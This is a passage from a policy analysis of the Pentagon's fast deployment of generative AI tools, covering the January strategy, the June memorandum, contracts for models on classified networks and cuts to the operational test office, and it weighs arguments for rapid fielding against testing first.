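Officials have published more about how much time the tools save. Michael said that AI could help draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives two examples from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. One tool cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another cut the time for a spot report, a short account of an event, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

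These figures don't include error counts from before and after, so they don't show whether the work stayed as good. They do suggest there is time for checking. Staff who spent 50 hours verifying the report to Congress would still save 145 hours. With a five-minute check of each spot report, the process would still be three times as fast as before.

### The January strategy

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to set the pace. One is GenAI.mil, which he wants available at every classification level. Another, Open Arsenal, is a plan to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project leaders had six months to give a first demonstration and must report progress monthly.

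Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no evidence for that judgment. He also ordered officials to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A good argument for this is that newer models do better on many tests, but replacing a model also makes the old model's test results out of date.

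Thirty days is enough for a useful test if the cases are ready beforehand. At ten minutes per answer, three people could check about 3,000 answers in a month of working days. If they found no errors, that would support the claim that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Preparing cases with known answers takes much longer, but testers can reuse them for the next model as long as its developer hasn't seen them.

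The strategy is ambiguous about testing. Hegseth called for removing "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may have meant obstacles that slow tests down, or that the tests are themselves obstacles. The last phrase favours the second reading. He repeated much of the list in a January speech, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, but did not clarify which he meant.

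Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base funding decisions mainly on those measures. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that adoption has replaced reliability as the measure of success. This is slightly overstated, because officials could define "mission impact" to include accuracy, but the strategy doesn't require anyone to count errors. The closest it comes is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which is aimed at ideological bias.

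Its orders on data may improve accuracy more. Commands had to deliver catalogues of their data within 30 days, and any office that refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal within a week. Sharing data allows automatic searches for conflicting records, such as the two entries on the Minab site, though someone still has to act on the results.

### The June memorandum

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies in June, in the memorandum that replaced National Security Memorandum 25. He wanted advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", but he also called for rigorous testing, a training curriculum and a test range for AI.

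Experts disagree about how much this changes. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Two former officials are more positive in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together and moves testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft experiments described earlier, sees more continuity than change but doubts that the White House will keep its promises.

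The memorandum sets deadlines for test methods and training, which supports Nguyen and Horowitz on what officials must do but does not show whether officials comply.

### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May, the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the purposes as combining data, improving commanders' understanding of a situation and supporting their decisions. These uses resemble the ship case much more than drafting job descriptions does. The announcement cites the number of GenAI.mil users and prompts as signs of success but does not mention accuracy tests.

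On 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the agreements. She asked for the full contracts and an explanation of how the department chooses a model for a task. She also asked how it validates AI-generated targeting information, and what internal tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models. The answers to these last two questions are the most obvious gap in the public evidence.

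Warren also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. Public benchmarks give a buyer at least a rough idea of how Gemini or ChatGPT performs, but outsiders had no Reflection model to test. The department may have tested all eight companies' products in secret. It could publish an error rate for a task such as summarising manifests without revealing much about its intelligence sources.

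### Cuts to the test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected to save $300 million a year and wrote that the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. The office later regained some of its staffing.

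GAO (2026) found that the cuts limited how many programmes the office could oversee and how closely. The end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff had more programmes to oversee, or programmes outside their expertise. Staff also feared that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests, though the GAO presents this as a concern rather than something that has happened.

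By August 2026, the office had also taken all its public reports off its website, including some that had been available for years. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. According to Defense News, an official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them.

The risk is plausible. At a conference in November, a manager from the technology company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example in which AI combined maintenance, supply and deployment records to forecast which units would soon be in difficulty, even if no single record showed this. Withdrawing reports that are already published does little, because other governments have had years to copy them. The case for withholding new reports is stronger, but the office could remove sensitive details and publish the rest.

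Critics see the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to avoid oversight. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation from Hegseth because the law requires the office to publish its annual reports. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, found it suspicious that the department had cut the office before requesting a much larger budget. The timing is consistent with an effort to avoid oversight but does not prove that this was the motive.

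Nothing published connects these cuts with the false ship report. The office oversees weapons programmes, so even at full strength it probably would not have reviewed an analyst's chatbot. The cuts matter for language models mainly because they leave the department with fewer people who know how to run independent tests with real users.

The staff who work on responsible AI are also short of time. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the GAO found that the department had not completed 29 of its 64 planned responsible-AI measures by April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the staff responsible for it were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a formal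 charter.

### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid deployment can point to the amount of material that nobody reads. The CDAO's data projects cover 800 sources, and the Defense Logistics Agency handles about 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). A person who spent one second on each transaction would need more than 400 years to look at them all. Ordinary software can process most such records, but it can't summarise thousands of messages written in different words and languages. Any warnings in unread messages are missed, so an imperfect summary may be better than none.

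People also make deadly mistakes without language models. The outdated entry for the Minab school stayed for years in a database that people maintained. Requiring a model to be nearly perfect before anyone may use it would set a standard that human analysts have never met. In the CORA study, doctors became more accurate with help from a model that was sometimes wrong.

Daily use can also quickly show developers things they would miss in a laboratory, such as which questions people ask and which answers they can't use. Hetrick's team built its cyber tool in a tent at Fort Campbell, beside the soldiers who needed it.

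Finally, supporters argue that rivals will not slow down. The Pentagon's top AI officer said in September, in response to calls to slow AI development, that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". If an enemy can find and understand targets sooner than American forces can, the delay may cost American lives that accuracy tests could not have saved.

### The case for testing first

Those who want testing before deployment can answer that errors from a shared tool spread differently from human errors. Two analysts who make independent mistakes will often contradict each other, which gives a supervisor a reason to look again. If both use the same model on the same documents, they may submit matching false reports that seem to confirm each other. The standard report format in the ship case also makes the evidence look carefully checked, when it may not have been.

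Officials told CNN that analysts have no single standard for verifying AI output. An office that rereads every source and one that only checks the spelling could both say that a person reviewed the report. The department can't count on human review as a safeguard until it knows what reviewers do and how many errors they catch.

Analysts and project leaders also have reasons not to report failures. An analyst who reports a false summary may have to admit they believed it. A project leader whose funding depends on usage has little to gain from publicising errors that might put users off. These pressures are easy to infer from the January strategy, but nobody has published figures on how many errors users notice or how many they report.

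### The facts in dispute

The two sides differ most on whether people make fewer serious errors with a model than without one. No published study answers this for military intelligence. The medical trials mostly show gains or no clear change. An agency could find out by comparing the serious errors analysts make with and without the model on old cases with known answers.

They also disagree about how much an organisation learns from use, which depends on whether people discover the model's errors. A program with faulty code written by a model may crash the same day, but an analyst may never find out that a model misidentified the cargo in a sealed container. Developers may therefore learn little about that task even from millions of prompts. The argument for learning through use is strong for software and paperwork but weak for much intelligence work.

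A third dispute is over how much harm waiting would do. The published record supports the case for moving quickly in one respect, since the testing manual still excluded generative AI 19 months after it took effect. Banning chatbots until officials had finished the rules would have kept useful tools from millions of people. But an agency can run a month-long test of one task without a complete set of rules, and the January strategy's 30-day target leaves enough time for that.

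There is little public evidence on how much military advantage a few months' lead would bring. The Chinese tracking firms' claims are unverified, and the American figures on time saved mostly concern administrative work. A false report can also cancel out the benefit of speed by sending forces to the wrong ship.

Fast deployment is easier to justify for job descriptions and first drafts of routine reports, because errors there usually do little harm and someone will often notice them. A single error in a report that could lead to the use of force can be disastrous and may not be noticed in time, so the case for testing first is much stronger there. The January strategy sets the same 30-day target for both kinds of work.

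Nguyen wants lawmakers to write the June memorandum's assurance requirements into the defence and intelligence bills and to fund independent evaluation. Congress could limit a statutory test to AI-assisted reports that might lead to the use of force, which would leave most of GenAI.mil's users unaffected. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive the test because it would be set by law.
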